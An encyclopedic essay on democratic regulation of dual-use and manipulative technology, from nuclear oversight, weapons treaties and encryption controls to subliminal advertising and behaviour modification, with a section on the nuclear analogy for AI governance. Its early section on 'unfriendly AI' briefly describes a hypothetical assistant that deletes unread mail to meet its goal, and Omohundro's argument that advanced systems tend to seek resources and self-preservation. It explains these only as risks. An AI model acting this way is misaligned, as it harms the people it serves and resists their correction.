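# Democratic regulation of harmful and manipulative technology, from the atom to AI

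## What counts as an unfriendly technology

Through democratic regulation of technology, self-governing societies try to decide which machines, substances and techniques people may build, sell and use, and on what terms. Most of this regulation is routine, such as building codes, drug approvals and traffic laws. Regulation becomes hard when a technology does great good and great damage by the same means, when it affects people without their noticing, or when it might one day act against them. Since 1946, democratic governments have had to deal with atomic energy, encryption, subliminal advertising, genetic engineering and most recently artificial intelligence. Each time, they have had to define in law which systems a rule covers and find someone they trust to apply it.

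"Unfriendly technology" is a convenient label for technology that is dual-use, is manipulative, or pursues goals that conflict with human interests. It is not a legal category. Statutes use narrower terms, and much of the difficulty of regulation is in choosing them.

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, for example, but it can also be made into improvised bombs. Official definitions are often narrower. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, European Union export law covers items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, contrasts definitions like this, based on the nature of the item, with others based on its user and context. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, for instance, described the problem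 in biology as the misuse of legitimate techniques for bioterrorism, and researchers at the University of Maryland went further and included research that causes harm by accident. The distinction between civil and military uses misses harmful uses by non-military groups, such as terrorists or police forces with spyware. EU rules now include separate controls on cybersurveillance exports to protect human rights. *Concept of Dual Use* favours a broader definition, in which the harmful purpose either involves weapons or aims at large-scale harm by any means.

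Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning, often covertly. A retailer manipulates customers by putting a countdown clock beside an "offer" and setting it to restart whenever the page is reloaded. Stating the true closing date would be giving information, even if the sale were just as profitable. Lawyers and researchers define manipulation in competing ways, but it matters politically because the people being influenced also vote on the rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), argues that the algorithms that select news can undermine self-rule because they shape the information on which citizens base their decisions.

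Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, coined the term "friendly AI" for very capable systems that reliably act on human values. An unfriendly AI is a system whose goals conflict with human interests, even if it has no malice. For example, an AI assistant told to keep an office manager's inbox empty might delete the unread mail, which meets its goal but leaves the manager worse off. The worry about advanced systems is that they could have the same mismatch and far more power. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced goal-driven system will tend to acquire resources and preserve itself unless its designers take special precautions. By 2003, people were already disputing whether a public agency should monitor AI development for such dangers.

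### Intent, capability and harm

Any law on harmful or manipulative technology needs a scope test, a rule for deciding which systems it covers. Legislators can base this test on what the maker or user intends, what the system can do, or the harm it causes.

Judging a technology by its users' intent fits ordinary moral judgement, since a farmer and a bomb-maker may buy the same fertiliser. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) makes intent central. It holds that a threat exists when some group intends the bad use, so the same item can count as dual-use in one country and decade but not in another. Car bombs were a threat in Northern Ireland but, Forge assumes, are not one in Iceland. But a fertiliser seller cannot see a buyer's intentions, and a prosecutor has to prove them. Forge notes that Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate itself, which means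 officials rely less on judging intent. Governments' intentions are just as hard to judge. States seldom threaten to use nuclear weapons, so for research that could lead to weapons, Forge refers to risk rather than threat, meaning the likelihood that somebody will use the findings for that purpose.

Intent is also too narrow a test. *Philosophical Aspects of Dual Use Technologies* (Pustovit and Williams, 2008) adopts the philosopher Seumas Miller's division of outcomes into the intended, the unintended but foreseen, and the unforeseen. A law that considered only purpose would cover only intended outcomes, so it would miss careless laboratories and well-meaning developers of unfriendly AI.

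A capability test avoids this by looking at what the machine can do, but harmless uses draw on the same capabilities. Forge gives the example of a technique for spraying bacteria a few microns across as a fine mist, which foresters use against gypsy moths. The technique can also disperse anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. A rule that covered everything capable of making such a mist would cover pest control, and Forge concludes that if any theoretical bad use were enough, the category would become unmanageably large. Capability limits also become outdated. In the *Preface* to the volume by Harris and colleagues, Rosner observes that rare capabilities become ordinary and can then no longer be controlled by enforcement. A budget laptop now far exceeds the computers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The compute thresholds in current AI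 law, which cover a model according to how much computation it uses, face the same problem.

A harm test leaves harmless products alone and is easy to defend in a legislature, but it acts only after harm has occurred. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recounts an American case in which officials withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but the deskilling and automation of social work it had brought remained. He argues that this kind of accountability comes too late for the people a system has already hurt. With weapons, the failure may be permanent. Forge points out that a failure to control a shipment of material happens once, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be taken back once it is out. Blame is also hard to assign after the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people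 share knowledge and control that no individual can fairly be held responsible for the result.

Most workable definitions mix the tests. Forge's provisional definition counts an item as dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised weapon, provided that weapons were not its primary purpose. He leaves the threshold for "sufficiently" to context and to a system of values, which he wants people to state openly. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes dropping the binary and having regulators name specific undesirable uses in politics, security, intelligence and military affairs. A list of uses is narrower than a capability test and easier to enforce than a test of motive, but it can include only uses that somebody has thought of.

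### The Collingridge dilemma

That limit is one half of a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar in science and technology studies, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. People can seldom do both. In the early years they can change the technology, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

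Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, discusses Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The damage is now obvious, but the design and use of cars are hard to change. Collingridge called the first predicament the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. He argued that technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that constituencies form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

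The dilemma explains why every scope test carries a risk. A legislature that regulates by capability, before anyone is hurt, relies on a prediction that may be wrong. But if it waits for harm, the industry, its customers and its workers may already depend on the product.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help, because decision-makers in the early years cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and costs little to undo. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies. They add that a system of many small units is more flexible than a few huge plants that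 rely on specialised infrastructure.

Croy found a flaw in Collingridge's argument. Correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody suspected the danger. Collingridge's advice therefore depends on the foresight he had ruled out. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could have said much more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about those of the automobile. A sensible policy therefore keeps some correctable options among those under development without demanding that every project be correctable. The case for going slowly is stronger when experience has shown that a failure would be dangerous. This doctrine is weaker than Collingridge's but more usable, since legislators rarely face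 total ignorance or complete lock-in.

### What "democratic" can mean

Somebody has to judge which risks are high enough to act on and which mistakes are worth giving something up to avoid. That judgement can be democratic in several ways. Elected representatives may make the law and leave an agency to apply it. A lay panel, made up of citizens who were not chosen for technical expertise, may hear evidence and give an advisory or binding judgement. Or the public may claim a say over the economy that produces the technology, including what firms build and how they use it on their own staff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers since the 1980s, including Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg, who have wanted ordinary people to help shape technology. It also describes some later writers who think taking part in the existing process is not enough and want marginalised communities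 to contest the process itself.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the term "weak democratic control" for a standard that covers only the state's own use of AI. It requires that governments disclose the systems they use, that they use them under laws which voters can influence through fair elections, and that an authority independent of the executive supervises them. He borrows the idea for this authority from the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government that could audit, censure and impeach officials, and impose corrective measures. Taiwan adopted a version of it. Despite its name, weak control is a demanding standard. Bogiatzis-Gibbons doubted in 2024 that any existing system met it, and he found that even the public AI registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness for many entries.

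Strong democratic control widens both what the public controls and who counts as the public. It takes in private systems, and it gives a binding say to the people who use a system or live with its effects. He does not mean that citizens should vote on source code. Following the philosopher Carol Gould, he separates five senses in which anyone can control a technology:

- technical control, which is operating it, as when someone directs a robot;
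- tactical control, over who may use it, where and how, in a particular factory or benefits office;
- design control, through constraints on development such as accuracy measures;
- regulatory control, over permitted and prohibited uses;
- production control, over what anyone may make at all.

Strong control would normally consist of regulatory control plus some tactical control. For warehouses that track their workers' movements, society as a whole might set broad rules on tracking, and workers' representatives on each site would supervise it. Citizens' assemblies would decide the general purposes for which anyone may use AI, and separate bodies would deal with sectors such as policing or elderly care.

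He mostly sets aside production control, arguing that many AI systems, unlike vaccines or nuclear power, need only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. This is true of small models but much less so of the largest language models. According to the same paper, their need for computing power favours a market of a few big companies, which are much easier for a state to find than individuals with laptops.

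Critics often object that the public does not understand AI well enough to control it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that citizens can decide which values a system should serve without choosing its training data or accuracy metrics. He adds that they can test experts' claims about its effects, with help from a mixed expert secretariat or through adversarial questioning. The reply is fair, but the difficulty then becomes choosing the experts, and he concedes that experts without rivals can capture an assembly.

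### The regulator's tools

Whichever body decides, it has fairly few tools. A ban forbids making, selling or using something, in general or for a stated purpose. A licence makes an activity unlawful until a regulator has approved the operator or the product. A standard fixes properties that every product must have, such as the strength of a seat belt. A disclosure duty requires a maker or user to give specified facts to the public or to officials. Inspection gives officials the right to enter premises, examine records and test the product. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, and the prospect of paying may encourage care.

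The dilemma affects these instruments differently. A pre-emptive ban or licence relies on prediction, while liability applies only after an injury. Disclosure and inspection come closest to Collingridge's advice because they help people discover mistakes sooner. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that standards bodies settle questions of value among experts and interest groups, with no democratic franchise behind them, even though standards look like the most technical choice on the list.

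An oversight body is a public institution with a mandate to examine a technology and report on it, license it or restrict it. It can hold any of these powers and still fail. One cause is a dual mandate, which requires a single agency both to promote a technology and to regulate it. An agency that must both expand air travel and ground unsafe aircraft will see each grounding as a setback to its other task. Another cause is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. A regulator may depend on the industry for technical knowledge, or hire staff from the companies and later lose them to the same companies, and gradually come to see the problems as the companies do. Capture is hard to detect from outside because a captured regulator and an honest one that has found a product safe will both issue the same approval.

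## Nuclear technology, chemical weapons and encryption, 1946 to 2000

For twenty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. It is a well-documented example of how a dual mandate affects a regulator. Between 1946 and 2000, governments also established international inspections for nuclear material and chemical weapons, agreed to a treaty on biological weapons that has no inspectors, and tried to control encryption, largely without success.

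### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history, describes a five-member commission with a virtual government monopoly over the technology. The commissioners were civilians, but the law dealt mainly with weapons, raw materials and secrecy, and allowed no private commercial use. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) adds that the commission owned all fissionable material and that the act banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission.

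Secrecy left voters with little to debate. Whole categories of nuclear information were "born secret", or classified by default until an official reviewed and released them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee pursued the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had lobbied with some success for civilian control. Several members faced selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies, and their lawyers often could not see relevant information because officials cited national security. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from wartime espionage. When papers on fission grew scarce in an American physics journal, Soviet physicists inferred from the silence that a bomb was a serious possibility and pressed Moscow to act.

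A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the nuclear industry to private companies. American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would win a race to build civilian reactors, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The act gave the AEC three tasks: making weapons, encouraging private nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new technology.

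The conflict surfaced within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. It then voted three to one to issue a construction permit, adding the word "conditional". In Walker's account, officials cared about safety but found it easier to assume that science would solve the safety problems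 than that companies would build the reactors.

The Joint Committee responded in 1957 with reforms that made the panel a statutory body, made its licensing reports public, and required a hearing on every reactor application. Its chairman attached them to a bill that the AEC badly wanted, which added $500 million of government accident cover to the $60 million per reactor available from private insurers. Although the committee objected when the AEC hid a risk, it also pressed the agency to build reactors faster. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC was moving too slowly, and two members had proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. The committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work.

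By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that their containment buildings might not hold after a meltdown. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water if the normal coolant escaped. The AEC nevertheless diverted money from research on existing reactors to the breeder reactor. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the same break as the normal coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was troubling but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and even withheld it from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder.

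The AEC had separated its regulatory and promotional staff in 1961 and moved them to different sites in 1963, but the commissioners still made the final decisions on both regulation and promotion. In the early 1970s, disputes over emergency cooling, waste and the environment destroyed much of the public's remaining trust, and critics compared the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse. The energy crisis of 1973–74 finally prompted the AEC's breakup. During the crisis, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster, and President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission*, a history by two government historians (Wellock and Boyle 2025), dates the start of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the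 Department of Energy in 1977, took over development.

After the split, safety judgements were harder to override for the sake of building more reactors, but the new regulator still had gaps in its knowledge. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. Regulators had thought a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of such an accident. The containment held and very little radiation escaped.

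### The Baruch Plan and international inspection

In June 1946, weeks before the first Atomic Energy Act became law, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. Countries would hand nuclear technology to an international body, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over the punishment of violators. The two sides never agreed on either point.

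*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. These explanations are consistent, since the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb and would have had to accept controls while the United States kept its weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

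The body that did emerge was more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, leaves nuclear material in national hands and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. It also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, so it has a dual mandate of its own. For a non-nuclear-weapon state in the 1968 treaty, the checks, known as safeguards, work as follows:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material to the agency and supplies design information for the plants that handle it.
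2. Plant operators record what comes in and what goes out, and take stock at intervals. The state reports the figures to the agency.
3. Inspectors visit, compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take measurements and samples.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel.
5. The agency works out the balance. The opening stock, plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock, gives the "material unaccounted for".
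6. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors can find that it has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 left, so if the stocktake finds 547, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal because instruments are imprecise and material sticks in pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether measurement error could explain the gap, and compare it with the amount that might make a bomb, which the agency sets at eight kilograms of plutonium. In a plant that processes several tonnes a year, a one per cent error would be larger than that, so inspectors cannot rule out a diversion from the accounts alone.

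A more serious weakness is that this system starts from what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in states that accept it.

Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Nobody can say how many there would have been without inspections. Vermeer thinks the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread civilian nuclear technology and led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, probably also sped up proliferation.

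### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are enforced very differently, but both define what they ban mainly by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes, in suitable types and amounts. A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep anthrax, and a plastics factory can use phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War.

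The chemical treaty, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. These chemicals are divided into three lists. Nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, are on the list with the tightest limits, and phosgene is on the list with the lightest. The treaty bans weapons based on their intended use, but inspections depend on what a chemical or plant could be used for, so inspectors do not have to guess motives. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, although none had done so by 2000.

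The biological treaty has no verification system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the treaty, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add a compliance protocol but failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' volume on dual-use technologies, Harris notes that American biotechnology and drug companies had opposed on-site inspections. Inspectors also cannot account for germs by weight, as the IAEA does for plutonium, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

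### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government concern. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and businesses began to need it for computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them.

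According to Vermeer, the NSA started clumsily. It failed to persuade the foundation to stop funding the research, then warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency changed course and began public talks with academics, who came to accept a limited security review of their research.

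Over the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could export strong products only if they included key escrow, in which someone holds a spare key for authorised requests. A form of capability test, based on key length, determined which products the export rules covered. In the 1990s the usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys (2 to the power of 40). In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message with a 40-bit key in about eight days. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to try them all.

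The bigger problem was that the export controls applied to knowledge. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a printed book containing encryption programs but not of a disk containing the same programs. Opponents argued in court that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the publication of code. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases and legislation then weakened the controls, and the government largely dismantled them within a few years.

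Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, though determined users, who probably worried the security services most, could still get it. He also finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Weak "export-grade" options survived in technical standards and were still causing security holes in 2015, long after the policy had ended. He thinks policymakers failed because they lost the agreement of researchers and businesses, and because code is hard to contain. The 1979 compromise suggests that the loss of agreement mattered a great deal, because encryption was no more tangible then but few businesses depended on it.

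### What makes a technology governable

Harris places technologies on a spectrum by how easy they are to govern, with nuclear technology at one end, information technology at the other and biology in between. Harris's chapter covers cyber weapons, not encryption, but the contrast between nuclear and information technology, in the materials they require and who holds them, applies to both.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
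|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | A few, mainly enriched uranium and separated plutonium | More than 125 controlled pathogens and toxins | No special materials |
| Difficulty of making a weapon | Very costly; needs a national programme | Pathogens increasingly cheap; effective weapons hard to make | Often easy and cheap; advanced ones difficult |
| Holders | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Laboratories in many countries | Almost anyone with a computer |
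| Worst effects | Mass death and destruction | Mass death | Mainly economic damage; deaths only indirectly |

Harris attributes the differences mainly to these factors and to history. Governments developed nuclear technology for war, whereas biological and information technology had well-established civilian uses before people recognised their dangers.

The explanation is strongest for materials. Inspectors can detect work with uranium and plutonium because it leaves traces, but work on a bomb's other components has no obvious signature and is hard to find. The cost and the number of holders are the same in both cases, so only the material can explain the difference. The number of holders is a weaker explanation because it is partly a result of governance. Export controls and the 1968 treaty were meant to keep it low.

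The comparison leaves out chemical weapons, which fit this explanation poorly. They cost far less than nuclear weapons and their ingredients are common and handled by many companies, yet they have an international inspectorate. Harris also acknowledges that economic and security interests have blocked governance proposals, which helps explain why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

What counts as governance also matters. Harris lists 27 kinds of measure, from treaties to codes of conduct, with examples where they exist. Biology has the most, with 25, while nuclear technology has 21 and part of another, and information technology has five. Nuclear technology leads on international inspection, which is only one of the 27 but is the one that lets countries check on their rivals. Lawmakers can therefore write many rules for a technology and still have no reliable way to see whether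 people obey them.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

Many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear governance, including calls for an "IAEA for AI". Vermeer sees three main similarities: both technologies have civil and military uses, both demand great resources and expertise, and some people think both could cause a global catastrophe. Supporters add that advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which governments might track much as they track uranium. According to Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on the comparison, Baker argued in 2023 that countries could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they prepared verification methods early and concentrated on chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines nuclear, chemical and biological agreements as well as export controls, and also stresses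 robust verification in its lessons for AI.

The first objections are that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than treaties do. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

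Critics also point out that people still dispute how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon did. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war, and he doubted that vague risks could support a strong agreement.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular nuclear institution would work for AI. The review also selected works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI, which probably favours authors who find the comparison helpful.

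Vermeer thinks the choice of regulatory model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style institutions might suit systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, he thinks aggressive controls might backfire, as they did with encryption. Both situations could arise with the same system. Training a frontier model may require thousands of scarce chips in a building that inspectors can visit, but once its weights are public, governments face much the same problem as they did with encryption code.

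## Subliminal advertising, behaviour modification and lie detectors, 1957 to 1988

Between 1957 and 1988, American and British authorities dealt with hidden messages on cinema screens. Congress also looked into government programmes to change the behaviour of prisoners and patients, and into machines that supposedly detected lies. With techniques that act on the mind, the main question was often whether they worked, which regulators of nuclear weapons did not have to ask after Hiroshima. Lawmakers usually had to act before anyone had a good answer.

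### Hidden messages in the cinema

On 12 September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary held a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that for six weeks that summer he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. The messages were subliminal, meaning too brief for viewers to notice consciously. According to Appel, in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary claimed that popcorn sales rose 57.5 per cent and Coke sales 18.1 per cent.

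Vicary's claim was weak from the start. He described no control group, published nothing in a scientific journal and produced few records. Accounts also disagree on how long the messages lasted. Appel gives 1/3000 of a second, while Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives three milliseconds, nine times as long. Rogers (1992) quotes a press release in which Vicary claimed that 45,699 people had seen the messages. That is nearly 1,100 people a day for six weeks, a surprisingly large audience for one suburban cinema.

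Other people's tests did not support Vicary's claims. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone now" during a television programme, and calls did not increase. In an American television test published the next year, ordinary advertisements raised a product's sales by 282 per cent, while hidden ones had no clear effect. In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Later accounts, including a timeline in *Scientific American*, go further and say he admitted faking the study.

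By then the public had been worrying for five years. *A virtual social H‐bomb*, a history of the controversy, calls many of the reactions fearful and wildly overblown, but there was some cause for suspicion. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that the television station WTWO had been experimenting with the technique for two months without its audience realising, and that lawmakers feared political tricks.

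American broadcasters acted before the government did. *The Subliminal* records a request in November 1957 that stations hold off using the technique, and by June 1958 the networks and their trade association had banned it. Vicary demonstrated the technique in January 1958 to members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Members of Congress introduced bills to outlaw it, but none passed. The FCC did not issue a formal notice until January 1974, after complaints about a television advertisement for a children's game that flashed the words "Get it". In the notice, the FCC declared such broadcasts contrary to the public interest, whether or not they worked, because they were meant to deceive. The federal rules, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, still refer stations to the notice.

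Time instead dates the FCC's policy to 1957, and reports that the agency later made an emergency exception for a station in Wichita, Kansas. Police there hoped a hidden message would persuade a serial killer to telephone them, but he did not call.

British law already covered subliminal advertising. In October 1958 a new commercial broadcaster, Television Wales and the West, flashed the words "keep watching" at viewers. In a confidential letter of 22 October, reproduced in The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising*, a minister welcomed an assurance that the television regulator strongly opposed any subliminal communication. Two weeks later the Postmaster General, Ernest Marples, told Parliament that subliminal advertising would break the Television Act of 1954, which required advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament,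 he added that the broadcaster had shown its message slowly enough for people to see it plainly, and had stopped using it on 21 October. The message that alarmed ministers was therefore probably not subliminal.

The next day an MP asked for a ban covering cinemas too. According to Hansard, the minister replied that cinemas were a matter for local licensing authorities. Parliament explicitly banned the practice on television in the Television Act of 1964, which Terra Media summarises. The current British rule for broadcast advertising, quoted in Clearcast's *NOG 3. Misleading Advertising*, covers very brief images and "any other technique that is likely to influence consumers" without their full awareness. This is broader than a rule based on the length of a flash, and it leaves the regulator to decide which techniques are likely to influence anyone. The European Union took a similarly broad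 approach when it banned certain subliminal techniques in AI.

Controlled experiments suggest that few hidden messages would pass that test. A 1996 meta-analysis of 23 experiments by Charles Trappey found a correlation of about 0.06 between seeing a subliminal advertisement and choosing the product. If half of all shoppers chose a product overall, an effect that size would mean that roughly 53% of those who had seen the message chose it, against 47% of those who had not. Center for Inquiry (1999) found no good evidence that hidden messages in advertisements could decide whether someone drank Coke or voted for a particular candidate, but considered the general idea less far-fetched than sceptics supposed. In 2006 Dutch psychologists flashed the name of an iced tea at volunteers and found that more of them chose it, but only if they were already thirsty. None of this work supports Vicary's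 claim that sales rose by more than half.

Public belief in the technique has long outlasted the evidence for it. In surveys from the 1980s, more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising, and about 70 per cent of those thought it increased sales. Psychologists later tested self-help tapes with hidden messages by secretly swapping some of the labels, so that some people who thought they were improving their memory were hearing messages about self-esteem. The messages had no effect of their own, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

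### The Ervin inquiry

The behaviour modification techniques that worried Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina had more evidence behind them than subliminal advertising did. Ervin, best known for chairing the Senate's Watergate hearings, also led the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, which spent about three years asking federal agencies which efforts to change people's behaviour they were paying for. The subcommittee published its report, *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification*, in November 1974.

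Psychologists usually took "behaviour modification" to mean the systematic use of rewards and penalties to encourage some habits and discourage others. The subcommittee also applied the term to drugs and brain surgery. Behaviour therapists complained that this put a teacher handing out gold stars in the same category as a surgeon destroying brain tissue. Their objection was reasonable, but the broad definition suited an inquiry into what the government could do to people without their consent.

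One programme it examined was START, at a federal prison hospital in Springfield, Missouri. Officials transferred disruptive prisoners there without asking them, locked them in their cells for most of the day and let them earn back ordinary privileges through good behaviour. Another was the Seed, a federally funded drug programme for teenagers in Florida, whose methods the report compared to North Korean brainwashing.

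Ervin thought the gravest danger of such methods was that they gave one person the power to impose values on another. His objection did not depend on every method working, and it grew stronger the more effective a method was. Some clearly did change behaviour, at least while the rewards lasted.

Consent was the practical difficulty. Many subjects were prisoners, mental patients or children, and the subcommittee found that agencies had few reliable ways of making sure they had agreed freely. A prisoner who hopes for parole, for example, has a reason to sign whatever the staff give him. In 1973 a Michigan court had considered the case of a man who agreed to experimental brain surgery intended to curb his aggression, after the state had confined him for some 17 years. The court ruled that someone held against his will in such an institution could not give valid consent to such a risky and uncertain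 operation. This reasoning made a signed form much weaker evidence of agreement, but it would not forbid every treatment in prison, since a well-tested drug with mild side effects calls for less caution.

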